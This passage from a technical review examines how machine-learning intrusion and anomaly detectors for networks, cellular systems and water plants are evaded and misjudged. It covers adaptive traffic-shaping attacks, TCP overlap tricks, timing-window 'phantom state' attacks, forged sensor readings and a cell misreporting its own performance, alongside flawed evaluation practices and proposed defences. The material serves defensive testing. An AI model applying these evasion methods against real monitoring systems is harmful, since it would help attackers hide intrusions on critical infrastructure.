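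A busy data-center server handles about 500 flows a second, so 1,000 probes equal two seconds of its traffic. Liu and colleagues say this is below the threshold for a scanning alarm in common detection products. On a quiet industrial network, where the same few machines communicate with each other all day, 1,000 unfamiliar connections would presumably be much easier to notice.

Giving the attacker false feedback does little to stop the attack unless much of the feedback is false. When 5 percent of the feedback was wrong, NetMasquerade's success rate fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points. At 30 percent it fell further, but the attack still worked. Once trained, NetMasquerade no longer needs feedback, because it can use its own estimate of success to decide when to stop changing a flow.

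### A certificate for the wrong changes

Liu and colleagues also attacked Whisper and the recurrent network when they were protected by BARS, which adds noise to a detector's features to certify that small changes in them can't alter its output. The attack's success rate stayed high on all eight datasets, and on some it was higher than without BARS, probably because the noise made the detector less accurate.

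The certificate may still be correct, because BARS certifies only feature vectors within a certain distance of the original. NetMasquerade's limit is ten changes to the traffic, and inserting a few packets can move a flow's features much further than the certified distance, as the two extra packets did in the ten-packet example.

Liu and colleagues suggest certifying against a number of inserted packets instead, training on flows altered at the packet level, or varying the model at random so that the attacker has no fixed target. The last suggestion calls for caution, because Athalye and colleagues defeated randomized image defences by averaging. But an attacker who learns one bit per probe would need extra probes to do that averaging, so randomness might at least make the attack slower and easier to notice. It should not count as a defence until someone has tested it against an attacker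 who expects it.

### Attacks borrowed from another model

Many studies test a detector with a transferred attack, meaning one developed against a different model. This takes little effort and fairly simulates an attacker who has no access to the target model, but it can be a badly misleading measure of the detector's own strength.

Liu and colleagues tested attacks on six detectors, including Kitsune. Traffic Manipulator, an earlier attack, shapes its changes using Kitsune's features. On traffic from the Waledac botnet, it succeeded 78.8 percent of the time against Kitsune but only 10.2 to 36.6 percent of the time against the other five. NetMasquerade, which trained against each detector separately, succeeded at least 92.9 percent of the time against all six. A test using only Traffic Manipulator would therefore overstate how much stronger the other five are than Kitsune.

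When an attacker trains a copy of the target and uses it to design the attack, the choice of copy also affects how much damage the attack does. Gajjar and colleagues trained several copies of the xApp that detects jamming from spectrograms. They used each copy to compute a single change for all inputs, with a budget e of 0.5. The change computed from a DenseNet copy reduced the xApp's accuracy to 37.3 percent, while the one from a ResNet copy reduced it only to 76.4 percent, although both copies agreed with the xApp on about 99 percent of inputs. A single-layer copy that agreed on only 62.3 percent did slightly more damage than ResNet. Testing with only the ResNet copy would have given a robust accuracy about twice as high as testing with the DenseNet copy.

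The 2026 studies of traffic classifiers differ in whether their attacks adapted to the target and whether the adversarial examples could have been sent over a network.

| Study | Did the attack adapt to the target? | Could someone send the altered traffic? |
|---|---|---|
| elShehaby and Matrawy, daily retraining | To the first day's model only | No, it altered feature vectors |
| NetDiffuser | Yes, with full knowledge of the model | Not shown, since it altered extracted features |
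| PLAA | Yes, using the detector's class probabilities | Built from packets, but not tried on a live target |
| NetGuise | Trained on substitutes, and on each updated classifier in the retraining test | Yes, 200 flows replayed through a test network |

The ranking of model families can reverse depending on whether the attack adapts. In the retraining experiment, the linear model was the weakest of the three under the fresh gradient attack, but the most accurate after one retraining, when the attack was out of date. Someone who saw only the later result might install the linear model for its robustness, even though an attacker with current knowledge could defeat it most easily.

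### One defence over time

The jamming detector also provides a rare case in which researchers returned to a published network defence with a different attack. Chiejina and colleagues proposed to protect it with distillation, which trains one network on the outputs of another. A classifier turns its scores z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities with the formula

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is called the temperature. With scores of 4 and 0, the probabilities are 98 and 2 percent at T = 1, but 60 and 40 percent at T = 10. Chiejina and colleagues trained a "teacher" network at a high temperature and then a "student" of the same size, mostly to match the teacher's softened probabilities and partly to match the correct labels. The xApp then runs the student, which adds no delay to the control loop.

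At a budget of 0.1, the spectrogram student scored 96 percent, compared with 0 for the undefended model, and the metrics student scored 98.3 percent, compared with 3.7. Adversarial training did worse on both models.

There were reasons for doubt, however. Chiejina and colleagues used only a one-step and a five-step gradient attack, and left stronger ones to future work. The student's accuracy stayed close to its normal level at every attack budget they tried, which is a warning sign of gradient masking, although a robust model would also hold up at small budgets. Their comparison with an adversarially trained model was also uneven, because they trained that model on changes of size 0.02 and tested it on changes up to five times as large.

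Gajjar and colleagues later tested both defences on the spectrogram model with their black-box attack. They measured the average size of the changes, which in their one-step attacks is close to e. The attack needed changes only 0.05 larger to overcome distillation and 0.16 larger to overcome adversarial training than it needed against the undefended model. They suggest that distillation failed because the attacker's copy reproduced the student's decisions, so the attacker didn't need the gradients that distillation hides.

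Adversarial training therefore ranked above distillation this time, reversing the earlier result, probably because Gajjar and colleagues trained more thoroughly, on 10,500 altered samples covering seven budgets from 0.02 to 0.5. They also generated the samples with the same kind of copy that the attacker used, which gave adversarial training an advantage a real defender might not have. On a second app, which switches cells off to save power, adversarial training was again better overall, but distillation did better at small budgets.

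The two papers contradict each other less directly than they may seem to, because the earlier one reports accuracy at budgets up to 0.1, while the later one reports how much larger the changes must be. At a budget of 0.1, the single change computed from the DenseNet copy barely affected even the undefended model, which kept 98.8 percent accuracy, so the black-box results don't show that the student's 96 percent at that budget was wrong. A white-box attack designed for the student would test that figure better.

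The later results show that distillation makes an attack only slightly harder. In slides on the same work, Gajjar and colleagues describe the protection from both defences as partial. Whether having to make a larger change hinders the attacker depends on the rest of the system. A malicious xApp that writes to the shared database can write a large change as easily as a small one, unless something checks the values.

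### A test protocol

The failures above suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to claim that a learned component resists attack.

1. Fix the threat model before choosing the attack, including a budget such as ten changes to a flow or 1,000 probes. Otherwise a developer can respond to a successful attack by declaring it out of scope.

2. Attack the whole system, including any filters, random steps and time limits. On the radio testbed, Gajjar and colleagues found that computing a new change for each spectrogram with DenseNet took four seconds, so the attack missed 87.5 percent of the spectrograms. A test on stored data would have overrated it. Stored data can also make a defence look better than it is, if the test omits a filter that the attacker could exploit.

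3. Include at least one attack that someone designed for this defence, and then score each input by the worst attack. Suppose one attack gets 40 of 100 malicious flows past a NIDS, another gets 35 past, and 20 flows are on both lists. Then 55 flows are vulnerable, and the attack success rate is 55 percent, not 40. This is an upper limit for an attacker who can't find out which attack works on which flow.

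4. Check that success rises with the budget, and keep raising the budget until the attack succeeds almost every time. When Gajjar and colleagues used a DenseNet copy to force one particular decision from the power-saving app, the success rate was 1.7 percent at a budget of 0.1, zero at 0.2 and 44.6 percent at 0.3. They think that clipping the altered values to the valid range caused the dip. A tester who had stopped at 0.2 would have reported complete protection, although a change computed directly from the app's own model succeeded 41.2 percent of the time at that budget.

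5. Publish the code of the defence and the attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had access to the source code of all thirteen defences and used it to find weaknesses. An operator of critical infrastructure may have good reasons not to publish a working detector, but can still give it to independent testers.

6. Retest after every change, including retraining, a new alert threshold or an additional defence. Many of the papers that Tramèr and colleagues examined combined a new defence with adversarial training and claimed that the two together were stronger. In many of these cases the combination was weaker than adversarial training alone.

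## Why do high test scores fail to carry over to live networks?

A detector can score well in testing and then fail on a live network, even if no attacker adapts to it. Usually the test was too easy. Some models were effectively trained on the test data, and others learned to recognize quirks of the lab where the attacks were recorded.

### Leaked test data

Developers normally train a model on part of a dataset and test it on the rest. The test score is misleading if the two parts contain identical records, which happens easily with network traffic. Suppose a port scan, in which an attacker tries one port after another, leaves three identical records, and the developer randomly assigns 75 percent of all records to training. If one copy ends up in the test set, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set. The model could then classify the test copy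 correctly by memorizing the training copy.

Records that are merely similar can leak too. In the SWaT water-plant data, a tank's level barely changes from one second's record to the next. For several of its detectors, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) pooled SWaT records and split them at random, with 70 percent for training. With this split, about 91 percent of test records have the record immediately before or after them in the training set. In operation, a detector has to classify each new record without having trained on the next one. The paper kept the data in time order for a detector that reads sequences, and it warns that this detector's scores aren't directly comparable with those from the random split.

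Data snooping occurs when a model learns from information it wouldn't have in practice. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) measured how common this and nine other pitfalls were in 30 papers published over ten years at the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers checked each paper independently, and a third helped settle disagreements.

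Data snooping was at least partly present in 73 percent of the papers, and sampling bias, meaning that the data didn't represent the real problem, in 90 percent. Laboratory-only evaluation, unsuitable performance measures and inadequate threat models each affected more than half. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22 percent of the pitfall instances.

The 30 papers weren't a random sample. The reviewers counted a pitfall only when the paper or its published code and data clearly showed it, so the true rates among these papers may be higher. Arp and colleagues also surveyed 135 of the papers' authors, and the 49 who replied agreed with 63 percent of the findings on average.

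The counts don't show how much a pitfall inflated any particular score, so Arp and colleagues reran some experiments. In one, they compared Kitsune with a simple rule that counts packets over ten seconds and raises an alarm if the count is outside its usual range. The test used a recording of the Mirai botnet infecting a small wireless network, which Mirsky and colleagues had released with Kitsune. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the rule caught 99.6 percent of malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2 percent.

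The rule did so well because the packet rate changes sharply when the attack begins, and all benign traffic seems to stop at the same moment. On a real network, Mirai would probably be a tiny share of the traffic, and Arp and colleagues don't claim that their rule would find it there. But a high score on this recording is no evidence that a detector needs 115 statistics and a group of neural networks.

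### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that separates the classes in a dataset but has nothing to do with the task. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a tool that helps find shortcuts. Trustee trains a decision tree, a readable series of yes/no questions, to imitate a model's outputs. It then prunes the tree to a few important branches so that an expert can judge whether the questions make sense.

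One published neural network separated VPN traffic from other traffic almost perfectly, using the first 784 bytes of each session. A decision tree using only three of those bytes reproduced all its decisions on the test data. The ordinary traffic in the dataset had Ethernet headers, but about 90 percent of the VPN traffic didn't, which shifted the position of every later byte. The byte that held the protocol number in most VPN sessions therefore held part of a network card's address in ordinary sessions.

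Changing the three bytes didn't hurt the network's accuracy, because other header bytes also differed between the classes. When Jacobs and colleagues randomly altered the first 128 bytes, its accuracy fell to about 50%.

nPrintML, a detector that reads individual bits of packet headers, had a similar problem. It scored an F1 of 0.999 on CICIDS2017, a widely used intrusion dataset, but relied heavily on the time-to-live field, which starts at a value set by the sender's operating system and drops by one at each router. The attacking machines were outside the recorded network and the benign ones were inside, so this field alone separated much of the attack traffic from the benign traffic. A model retrained on only some bits of the TCP options still scored 0.990.

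Jacobs and colleagues then tested nPrintML on traffic from their campus network, where its average F1 was 0.28. It caught none of 1,344 denial-of-service flows and only 14 percent of port scans. Most scans in its training data consisted of one packet, so it had learned to identify scans by the lack of a second packet, but most scans on the campus network had more than one. Suricata, a conventional intrusion detector, labeled the campus traffic, and some of its labels may be wrong, but labeling errors are unlikely to explain why nPrintML missed every denial-of-service flow.

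CICIDS2017 also has very few examples of some attacks. Jacobs and colleagues set aside a quarter of it for testing, and that quarter contained three examples of Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server send back part of its memory. A model that combines many decision trees identified them perfectly. In the recorded attacks, the attacker never closed the connection between messages. When Jacobs and colleagues produced 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool, but closed the connection once the server had leaked data, the model caught none of them.

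They could examine only a handful of models because few researchers publish both code and data, and they say these cases aren't representative of the field. A sensible-looking tree from Trustee also doesn't prove that a model has no shortcuts left.

One way to remove a shortcut is to collect the data again, and *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes a platform for doing this. The researchers first used Trustee to find a time-to-live shortcut. After they collected new data, they used it to find another shortcut in the TCP window size. After a further round of collection, they saw no obvious shortcuts.

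### Wrong records and old attacks

Many of the records in CICIDS2017 were also wrong. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) reports that CICFlowMeter, the tool that turned the dataset's packets into flow records, ended TCP connections at the wrong point, so a record might describe only part of a connection. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) also lists duplicated features, miscalculated features and wrongly identified protocols.

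Some labels depended on the attacker's address and the time of the attack. This kind of rule also marks harmless connections from the same address during those hours as malicious. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) extended the audit to the dataset's 2018 successor.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) cites work by Lanvin and colleagues showing that such errors substantially change measured detection performance. It therefore uses a corrected release of CICIDS2017. It also removes exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels, and leaves out Heartbleed.

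Even after cleaning, the dataset contains only traffic from five days in July 2017. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, notes that users of this dataset and its successor have complained about deprecated attack tools. A detector trained on either dataset can't learn from newer attacks, and testing it on the same data won't show whether it misses them.

### Are newer datasets better?

*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) audits CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a recent dataset of 3.6 million traffic flows from internet-connected devices. In six of the dataset's seven attack categories, 99.5 percent of the flows came from one machine. The dataset's creators also recorded each type of attack in a separate period, so the time of a flow is a strong clue to its label.

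Timestamps raised detection rates most for ARP spoofing, in which an attacker redirects local traffic through their own machine. A model based on decision trees caught 35.7 percent of these flows using only traffic behavior, such as packet sizes and timing, and 99.5 percent when timestamps were added.

Roy and Minu also compared a random split with one that keeps each recording entirely in either the training or the test set. The table gives the tree-based model's results in percent.

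| Features available | Attacks caught, recordings kept whole | Attacks caught, random split | F1, recordings kept whole | F1, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except timestamps | 80.6 | 93.5 | 88.4 | 88.0 |
| Same, without addresses | 79.7 | 93.7 | 88.1 | 88.0 |
| Behavior only | 89.3 | 94.5 | 92.6 | 88.7 |
| Behavior and timestamps | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.6 |

In three rows, the random split raised the share of attacks caught by as much as 14 points, but F1 stayed level or fell. With behavior only, for example, more of the alarms were false. The averages come from three runs, and F1 in those rows varied by 6 to 8 points between runs when recordings stayed whole, so small differences mean little. Keeping recordings whole is the better split, but the last row shows that it doesn't help if the model can read the recording period from a timestamp.

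An overall score can also hide an attack that the model never catches. When given only behavioral features, the model had an F1 score above 92 percent but missed every flow of DNS beaconing, in which malware contacts its controller through ordinary-looking name lookups. When the features also included addresses, ports and protocol details, it caught 27.8 percent of those flows. Roy and Minu think the model had memorized the attacker's address, but their comparison removed the ports and protocol details at the same time, so it can't isolate the effect of the address.

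*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes a study in which Cantone and colleagues trained four classifiers on one dataset and tested them on three others. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to chance level.

Papers still report very high scores on old data. *From Detection to Response* (2026) reports 99.84 percent accuracy on the 2018 successor to CICIDS2017 and 95.30 percent on another dataset, and presents this as strong generalization. But it adjusted the loss weights and oversampling, both part of training, for the second dataset. The result suggests that the design can learn from two datasets, not that a detector trained on one network works on another.

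### Credit for a whole attack

SWaT's four test days contain 41 attacks, according to *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026). Researchers don't always use the same version of the dataset. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* drops seven signals that never change, while *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) drops two others. Choosing which signals to drop by looking at the test days is also data snooping.

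A larger problem is a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any one second of an attack, the rule counts every second of that attack as detected.

Point adjustment counts every second of an attack as detected if the detector flags at least one of them, so even random guessing can score well. In a 40,000-second test with ten 400-second attacks, a detector that ignores the sensors and flags each second with a probability of 1 percent would flag an average of 40 of the 4,000 attack seconds and 360 of the 36,000 normal ones. But it has a 98.2 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰) of flagging at least one second of a given attack, so after point adjustment an average of about 3,930 attack seconds count as detected. Precision, the share of flagged seconds that belong to an attack, also rises because the extra seconds count as correct alarms.

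| Scoring | Precision | Recall (share of attack seconds detected) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each second separately | 10% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Point adjustment | 92% | 98% | 0.95 |
| Point adjustment for recall only | 10% | 98% | 0.18 |

In a plant, this detector would raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average.

The 2022 study of fluid-handling plants makes a reasonable argument for point adjustment, which is that operators care whether a detector notices an anomaly, not how many times its score crosses the threshold. That justifies counting an attack as caught after one alarm, but not counting the alarm as hundreds of correct ones. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) suggests calculating precision before the adjustment, as in the last row of the table. It also describes a stricter variant that gives credit only if the alarm comes within a set time of the attack's start. This matters for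 the overflow attack, since an alarm in the last second comes too late to prevent the overflow.

Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores could earn a nearly perfect F1 under point adjustment. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested the proposed replacement measures on six benchmarks, not including SWaT. In a single run, a random detector rarely scored close to the best real one. Some of the new measures were still misleading when only the best of many random runs was reported, so Lyu recommends reporting single runs or stating the number of attempts.

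Some recent work on SWaT has dropped the adjustment. *PhaseNet++* (2026) divides the data into short windows and scores each one separately. However, about one in five of its test windows (546 of 2,626) contain an attack, far more than a plant would normally see.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Precision depends heavily on the share of inputs that are malicious. Suppose a network carries one million flows a day, ten of them malicious, and a network intrusion detection system (NIDS) detects 99 percent of malicious flows and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of benign ones. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and about ten correct ones, so its precision would be about 1 percent.

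- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Precision: 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1 percent

If an analyst needs five minutes per alarm, checking each day's alarms takes about 84 hours. For even half of the alarms to be genuine, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000 benign flows.

The same detector would have a precision of 99.5 percent on CICIDS2017, a standard dataset, because about one in six of its flows is malicious after the cleaning described above. *From Detection to Response* calls a false-alarm rate below 5 percent critical for preventing alert fatigue, but on the example network a 5 percent rate would mean 50,000 false alarms a day.

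Arp and colleagues trace this point about intrusion detection to a 2000 paper by Axelsson. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why operators used so few of the anomaly detectors that researchers had published, and they based a broader argument on the consequences of errors. Real traffic is diverse and keeps changing, so harmless events that look unusual are common. An anomaly detector flags unusual events, but the operator needs to know whether they are attacks.

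When only one flow in 100,000 is malicious, even rare kinds of harmless traffic can outnumber the attacks. Better models can reduce false alarms, but a developer can't tell whether they have done so from a test in which one flow in six is an attack.

### Tests that would show transfer

The easiest improvement is to split the data by time and place, by training on earlier traffic, testing on later traffic, and keeping whole recordings, machines or sites out of training. Roy and Minu also recommend removing addresses and timestamps, repeating the experiment with several random seeds and types of model, and reporting results for each attack separately. These steps can't make up for data from a single laboratory. Roy and Minu acknowledge that their results don't show how a detector would perform on other networks, because nearly all the attacks outside the ARP-spoofing category came from one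 machine.

Replaying traffic from another network is a harder test. The developers freeze the model and its alert threshold, then run the model on recordings they did not use to design it. The campus test of nPrintML was close to this. If the developers retrain the model or adjust the threshold after seeing the new recordings, they need a third network for the final test.

Neither test shows how many alarms operators would get. To find out, the detector has to run on a copy of live traffic while staff record its alarms but don't let them trigger any action. This silent trial should last long enough to include maintenance and equipment changes. In a water plant, it should also include a start of the standby pump, an event missing from SWaT's week of training data.

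Analysts can check each alarm in a silent trial, but they don't know how many attacks the detector missed. The operator therefore has to stage some attacks, within limits that are safe for the network. Thirty is a small number, because a detector that misses one attack in ten would still catch all thirty about 4 percent of the time. The staged attacks should also differ from those in the training data, as the new Heartbleed attacks did.

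A silent trial is less informative for a controller. If CUBIC sets the real sending rate while Aurora only records the rate it would have chosen, the trial doesn't measure the delays and losses that Aurora's choices would have caused.

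## How should inputs be checked before they reach the model?

A model computes an output for any numbers it receives, including a water level of minus 40 metres. Input validation means checking data before the model uses it, mostly with hand-written code. The order of the checks matters because a range check on a water level is worth little if the software read the level from the wrong bytes or from an intruder's message.

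### Who sent the data?

The first layer checks where a message came from and whether anyone altered it on the way. Typically, the sensor and the receiver share a secret key. The sensor computes a short tag from the key and the message, and the receiver repeats the computation. If someone without the key has changed the message, the two tags differ. A counter inside the message lets the receiver reject normal readings that an attacker recorded earlier and replayed. Many industrial protocols lack such protection. *AFL-ICP* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the physically isolated networks that early protocols ran on.

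Authentication stops outsiders from injecting readings or altering them in transit, but it doesn't stop errors from a worn sensor, forgeries from a hacked workstation that holds the key, or changes by a program with write permission.

Chiejina and colleagues' attack on the jamming detector used that kind of permission, as did an earlier attack by Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023). *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* describes how they gave a malicious xApp access to the database in which a simulated base station stored images of its radio signal. Another xApp read the images and classified any interference. Depending on the classification, the base station switched to a less dense encoding, changed frequency or did nothing. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier. Changing each pixel by at most about 4 percent reduced the classifier's accuracy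 on simulated 5G signals from 99.9 percent to zero. The base station then responded incorrectly to interference, and the network's capacity fell.

Sapavath and colleagues didn't test any defences. If the base station had tagged each image and the classifier had checked the tag when reading it, the check would have detected the change, as long as the malicious xApp didn't have the key. Checking tags only when data enters the database wouldn't have helped, because the xApp altered the images afterwards.

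### Reading packets as the device does

The next layer parses the message, turning its bytes into named values. A NIDS usually works on a copy of the traffic and may parse that copy differently from the machine it protects.

TCP, for example, splits a long message into segments and numbers the bytes so that the receiver can reassemble them. Suppose one segment carries bytes 1 to 4, "AT00", and a later one carries bytes 3 to 6, "TACK". Bytes 3 and 4 now have two values. A machine that keeps the older data gets "AT00CK", while one that keeps the newer data gets "ATTACK". The TCP standard doesn't settle which is right, so an attacker can look for a case where the NIDS gets the harmless "AT00CK" and the server gets "ATTACK".

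*Overlapping data in network protocols* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) tests nine kinds of overlap on three widely used detectors and four families of operating systems. For each protocol, the table gives the share of the 36 combinations in which the detector and the operating system disagreed.

| Detector | IPv4 | IPv6 | TCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suricata | 22% | 25% | 3% |
| Snort | 11% | 17% | 3% |
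| Zeek | 25% | 78% | 31% |

Suricata and Snort did better because an operator can tell them which operating system each protected machine runs, whereas Zeek treats all machines alike. The figures apply only when the operator has configured this correctly, which is hard with hundreds of machines and changing addresses. *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025) reports that, even with correct configuration, both detectors handled some three-segment cases differently from operating systems they had matched on every two-segment case. The exception was Snort with Windows.

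These tests used pattern-matching rules, but a learned detector that computes features from the same reassembled data would have the same disagreement. Kitsune is less exposed because its statistics don't depend on packet contents.

Following the official standard isn't enough either, since devices don't always follow it. Meng and colleagues found that libmodbus, a software library for the industrial protocol Modbus, processes packets with invalid protocol numbers when it should discard them. A monitor that followed the standard would ignore such a packet while the device acted on it. The same library can also misidentify where a message ends, which lets an attacker hide a command in the leftover bytes.

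Checking inputs is easier for a gateway that all traffic must pass through than for a monitor that receives a copy of the traffic. The gateway can discard anything ambiguous, such as overlapping segments with conflicting data, and forward the rest in a single standard form. This is called normalisation, and it means the operator does not have to predict how every device will interpret odd packets. However, if the gateway fails, it cuts off the traffic.

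### The phantom-state attack

An attacker can mislead even a detector that parses every packet correctly. Many industrial detectors sort packets into time windows and compute statistics for each window. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) moved packets from one window to the next by changing when the packets were sent. They call the result a phantom state, because the detector's record of the connection no longer matches its actual state.

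Their detectors used two-second windows and five statistics: the number of packets, the number of bytes, the time between the first and last packet, and the mean and spread of the gaps between packets. A packet due 1.95 seconds into a window counts towards the next one if it is delayed by just over 0.05 seconds. The attacker controls only the timing of their own packets and never queries the detector, but has to estimate the length and start of its windows. The attack shifts a packet only if the shift stays within the connection's normal variation in timing and below a fixed limit, which ranged from 0.1 to 1 second.

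Ennaji and colleagues tested 14 categories of malicious traffic from two datasets, ToN-IoT and DataSense. The table gives attack success rates for six of these categories at the one-second limit, against two models based on decision trees and one neural network.

| Traffic | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSense, distributed denial of service | 86.7% | 84.5% | 96.3% |
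| DataSense, denial of service | 79.4% | 81.1% | 91.4% |
| DataSense, malware | 10.4% | 9.8% | 27.8% |
| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22.5% | 17.0% | 23.5% |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6.1% | 5.6% | 40.7% |
| ToN-IoT, distributed denial of service | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first two rows need some caution. In DataSense, these attacks send few packets and work by keeping connections open, so a small shift can empty a window. An empty window produces no record for the detector to flag, so it counts as an evasion in the success rate, even though the packets are now in a neighbouring window where the detector may still flag them. In four of the ToN-IoT categories, the success rate was at most 1.4 percent.

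Ennaji and colleagues propose a repair based on two checks, but no repair has been tested. The first check looks for clock drift by comparing when packets arrive with when they were expected. The second compares a connection's timing with that of benign traffic as a whole. The clock-drift check missed 92.2 percent of the altered backdoor traffic at the 0.1-second limit but only 34.3 percent at one second, so it works best against the larger shifts, which also do the most damage. Ennaji and colleagues doubt that retraining the classifier alone would be enough, because the weakness is in how the system forms its windows.

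### Types, ranges and relations

Once the software has extracted the values, it can check each one separately. A water level should be a number in the right unit, lie between the bottom and the top of the tank, and have a recent timestamp. These checks catch missing values, unit mistakes and crude forgeries, but they let through false values within the range, which were all the attackers needed in the slow overflow attack.

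Software should check fields that give a length or a count before relying on them. Meng and colleagues were able to make libslmp2, another industrial library, read past the end of its memory because it used a count from the message without checking it.

The next layer compares values with one another. For example, a connection's total bytes should equal its packet count times its mean packet size. Grini and colleagues used similar rules to filter out impossible records. Such rules are useful where someone can write the features directly, as in the shared cellular database. They add little to a NIDS that computes its own features from packets. Real packets always give consistent statistics, so an attack built from them, such as PLAA, would pass.

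Other rules concern events over time. *Tracking Real-time Anomalies in Cyber-Physical Systems Through Dynamic Behavioral Analysis* (2024) describes a monitor for electricity grids that parses each protocol's packets and tests the values against rules in signal temporal logic. This notation expresses statements such as "when the breaker opens, the current falls to zero within a second". Mohan, Ravikumar and Govindarasu (2024), in *Distributed Intrusion Detection System using Semantic-based Rules for SCADA in Smart Grid*, apply rules about the meaning of messages to live substation traffic. A command that is permitted and well timed but wrong for the situation can still get past such rules.

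### Checking a tank against physics

Physical laws provide some of the most useful relations. Take a tank with a floor area of 1.5 square metres, an inflow of 2.0 cubic metres an hour and an outflow of 1.4. The water level must change at this rate:

(inflow − outflow) / area = (2.0 − 1.4) / 1.5 = 0.4 metres an hour

That is about 7 millimetres a minute. Suppose the level sensor reports a rise of 5 centimetres in one minute. The tank would have had to gain 75 litres in that minute, a net inflow of 4.5 cubic metres an hour instead of 0.6. Either at least one of the three readings is wrong or water is entering through a pipe without a meter, and the check can't show which.

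It would also expose the overflow attack in the SWaT data, in which the reported level fell by 3 centimetres a minute. In this tank, the same forgery would make the reported level fall by about 2.3 centimetres a minute while the flow meters showed the tank filling.

But the check needs some tolerance because sensors are noisy. If it allows a mismatch of 2 millimetres a minute, an attacker can still hide 210 millimetres of water in 105 minutes. Adding up the mismatch over many hours would catch slower forgeries, but it would also add up ordinary measurement errors. An inflow meter that reads 2 percent too high makes the calculated level drift above the true level by 2.7 centimetres an hour, or 64 centimetres a day.

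A forger who also controls the outflow reading can pass the check right away. They report an outflow of 2.0 cubic metres an hour instead of 1.4, and a constant level. The calculated rise is (2.0 − 2.0) / 1.5 = 0, which matches the false level. The real level is still rising by 0.4 metres an hour, so a tank with 20 centimetres to spare overflows after half an hour.

If the forged readings were true, the missing 0.6 cubic metres an hour should be arriving somewhere downstream. Each meter added to the check is another reading the attacker has to falsify, but an attacker may not need to falsify many. Ennaji and colleagues cite work by Zizzo and colleagues in which falsifying an average of 2.87 of 12 monitored sensors was enough to hide real SWaT attacks. That work targeted a neural network that had learned normal behavior from data, so the number could be different for a check based on equations.

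The independence of the sensors matters most. Two level sensors connected to the same workstation don't help much if an attacker controls that workstation. A separately wired pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank would help, and so would the mechanical float switch.

### A cell that misreports its own performance

Cellular networks have no equation as simple as the tank's, so a false report is harder to disprove. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) considers a network in which several companies operate cells and earn money by serving users. In the paper's attack, APATE, one cell sends false measurements about itself. Authentication can't stop this because the measurements do come from that cell.

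The network's controller forecasts the service quality a user would get from each nearby cell and moves users accordingly. The malicious operator trains a copy of the forecasting model, uses it to find small changes that raise the forecast, and adds those changes to its reports. In a simulation with six cells and 50 users, the malicious cell's average number of users rose from 4.27 to 10.61, an increase of 148.5 percent. (The paper gives the increase as 248.5 percent, but that is the new average as a percentage of the old one.) One neighbouring cell lost 43 percent of its users.

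Aizikovich and colleagues also built a detector, MARRS, which checks each cell's reports against the context of the whole network. For each cell, an autoencoder compresses 11 measurements taken over a period of time. A second autoencoder reconstructs those measurements from the compressed version and the average of the other cells' compressed versions. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, MARRS labels the report untrusted. Adding the context from other cells raised accuracy from 91.7 percent with the first autoencoder alone to 99.2 percent with both.

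MARRS caught every malicious report in the test, so all of its errors were false alarms. Its precision of 95.8 percent implies that about 18 percent of the test reports were malicious and that about 1 percent of the benign ones raised an alarm. At that rate, an operator checking six honest cells once a minute would get about 85 false alarms a day. Requiring several suspicious reports in a row removed the false alarms in the test but let some attacks through. Aizikovich and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1, and an operator might not have the attack examples needed to do the same.

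The 99.2 percent result for MARRS applies only to an attacker who ignores the detector, because APATE's false reports were designed to fool the forecasting model, not the detector. An adaptive attacker would look for reports that raise the forecast while keeping the reconstruction error below the threshold. This might be difficult for a cell that can't see the other cells' reports, but nobody has measured how difficult.

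Phones connected to neighbouring cells could also provide an independent check, because they can measure the suspect cell's signal strength and their reports don't pass through it. Signal strength is only one part of service quality, though, so the cell could still report false values for the rest.

### When an input fails a check

Designers have to decide in advance what happens to a rejected input. Discarding it is usually right if the authentication tag is wrong. A NIDS should raise an alert about traffic it can't parse, since attackers could otherwise avoid the model by sending malformed packets. To be cautious, the jamming detector can act as if there were interference, which slows the connection somewhat but keeps it usable.

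A controller that needs a water level can briefly use the last good value. The water in the example tank rises 3.3 centimetres in five minutes, which may be tolerable, but 40 centimetres in an hour. Designers should therefore set a time limit, after which a fallback takes over. They should also expect attackers to send bad data to keep the system in its slower or more cautious mode.

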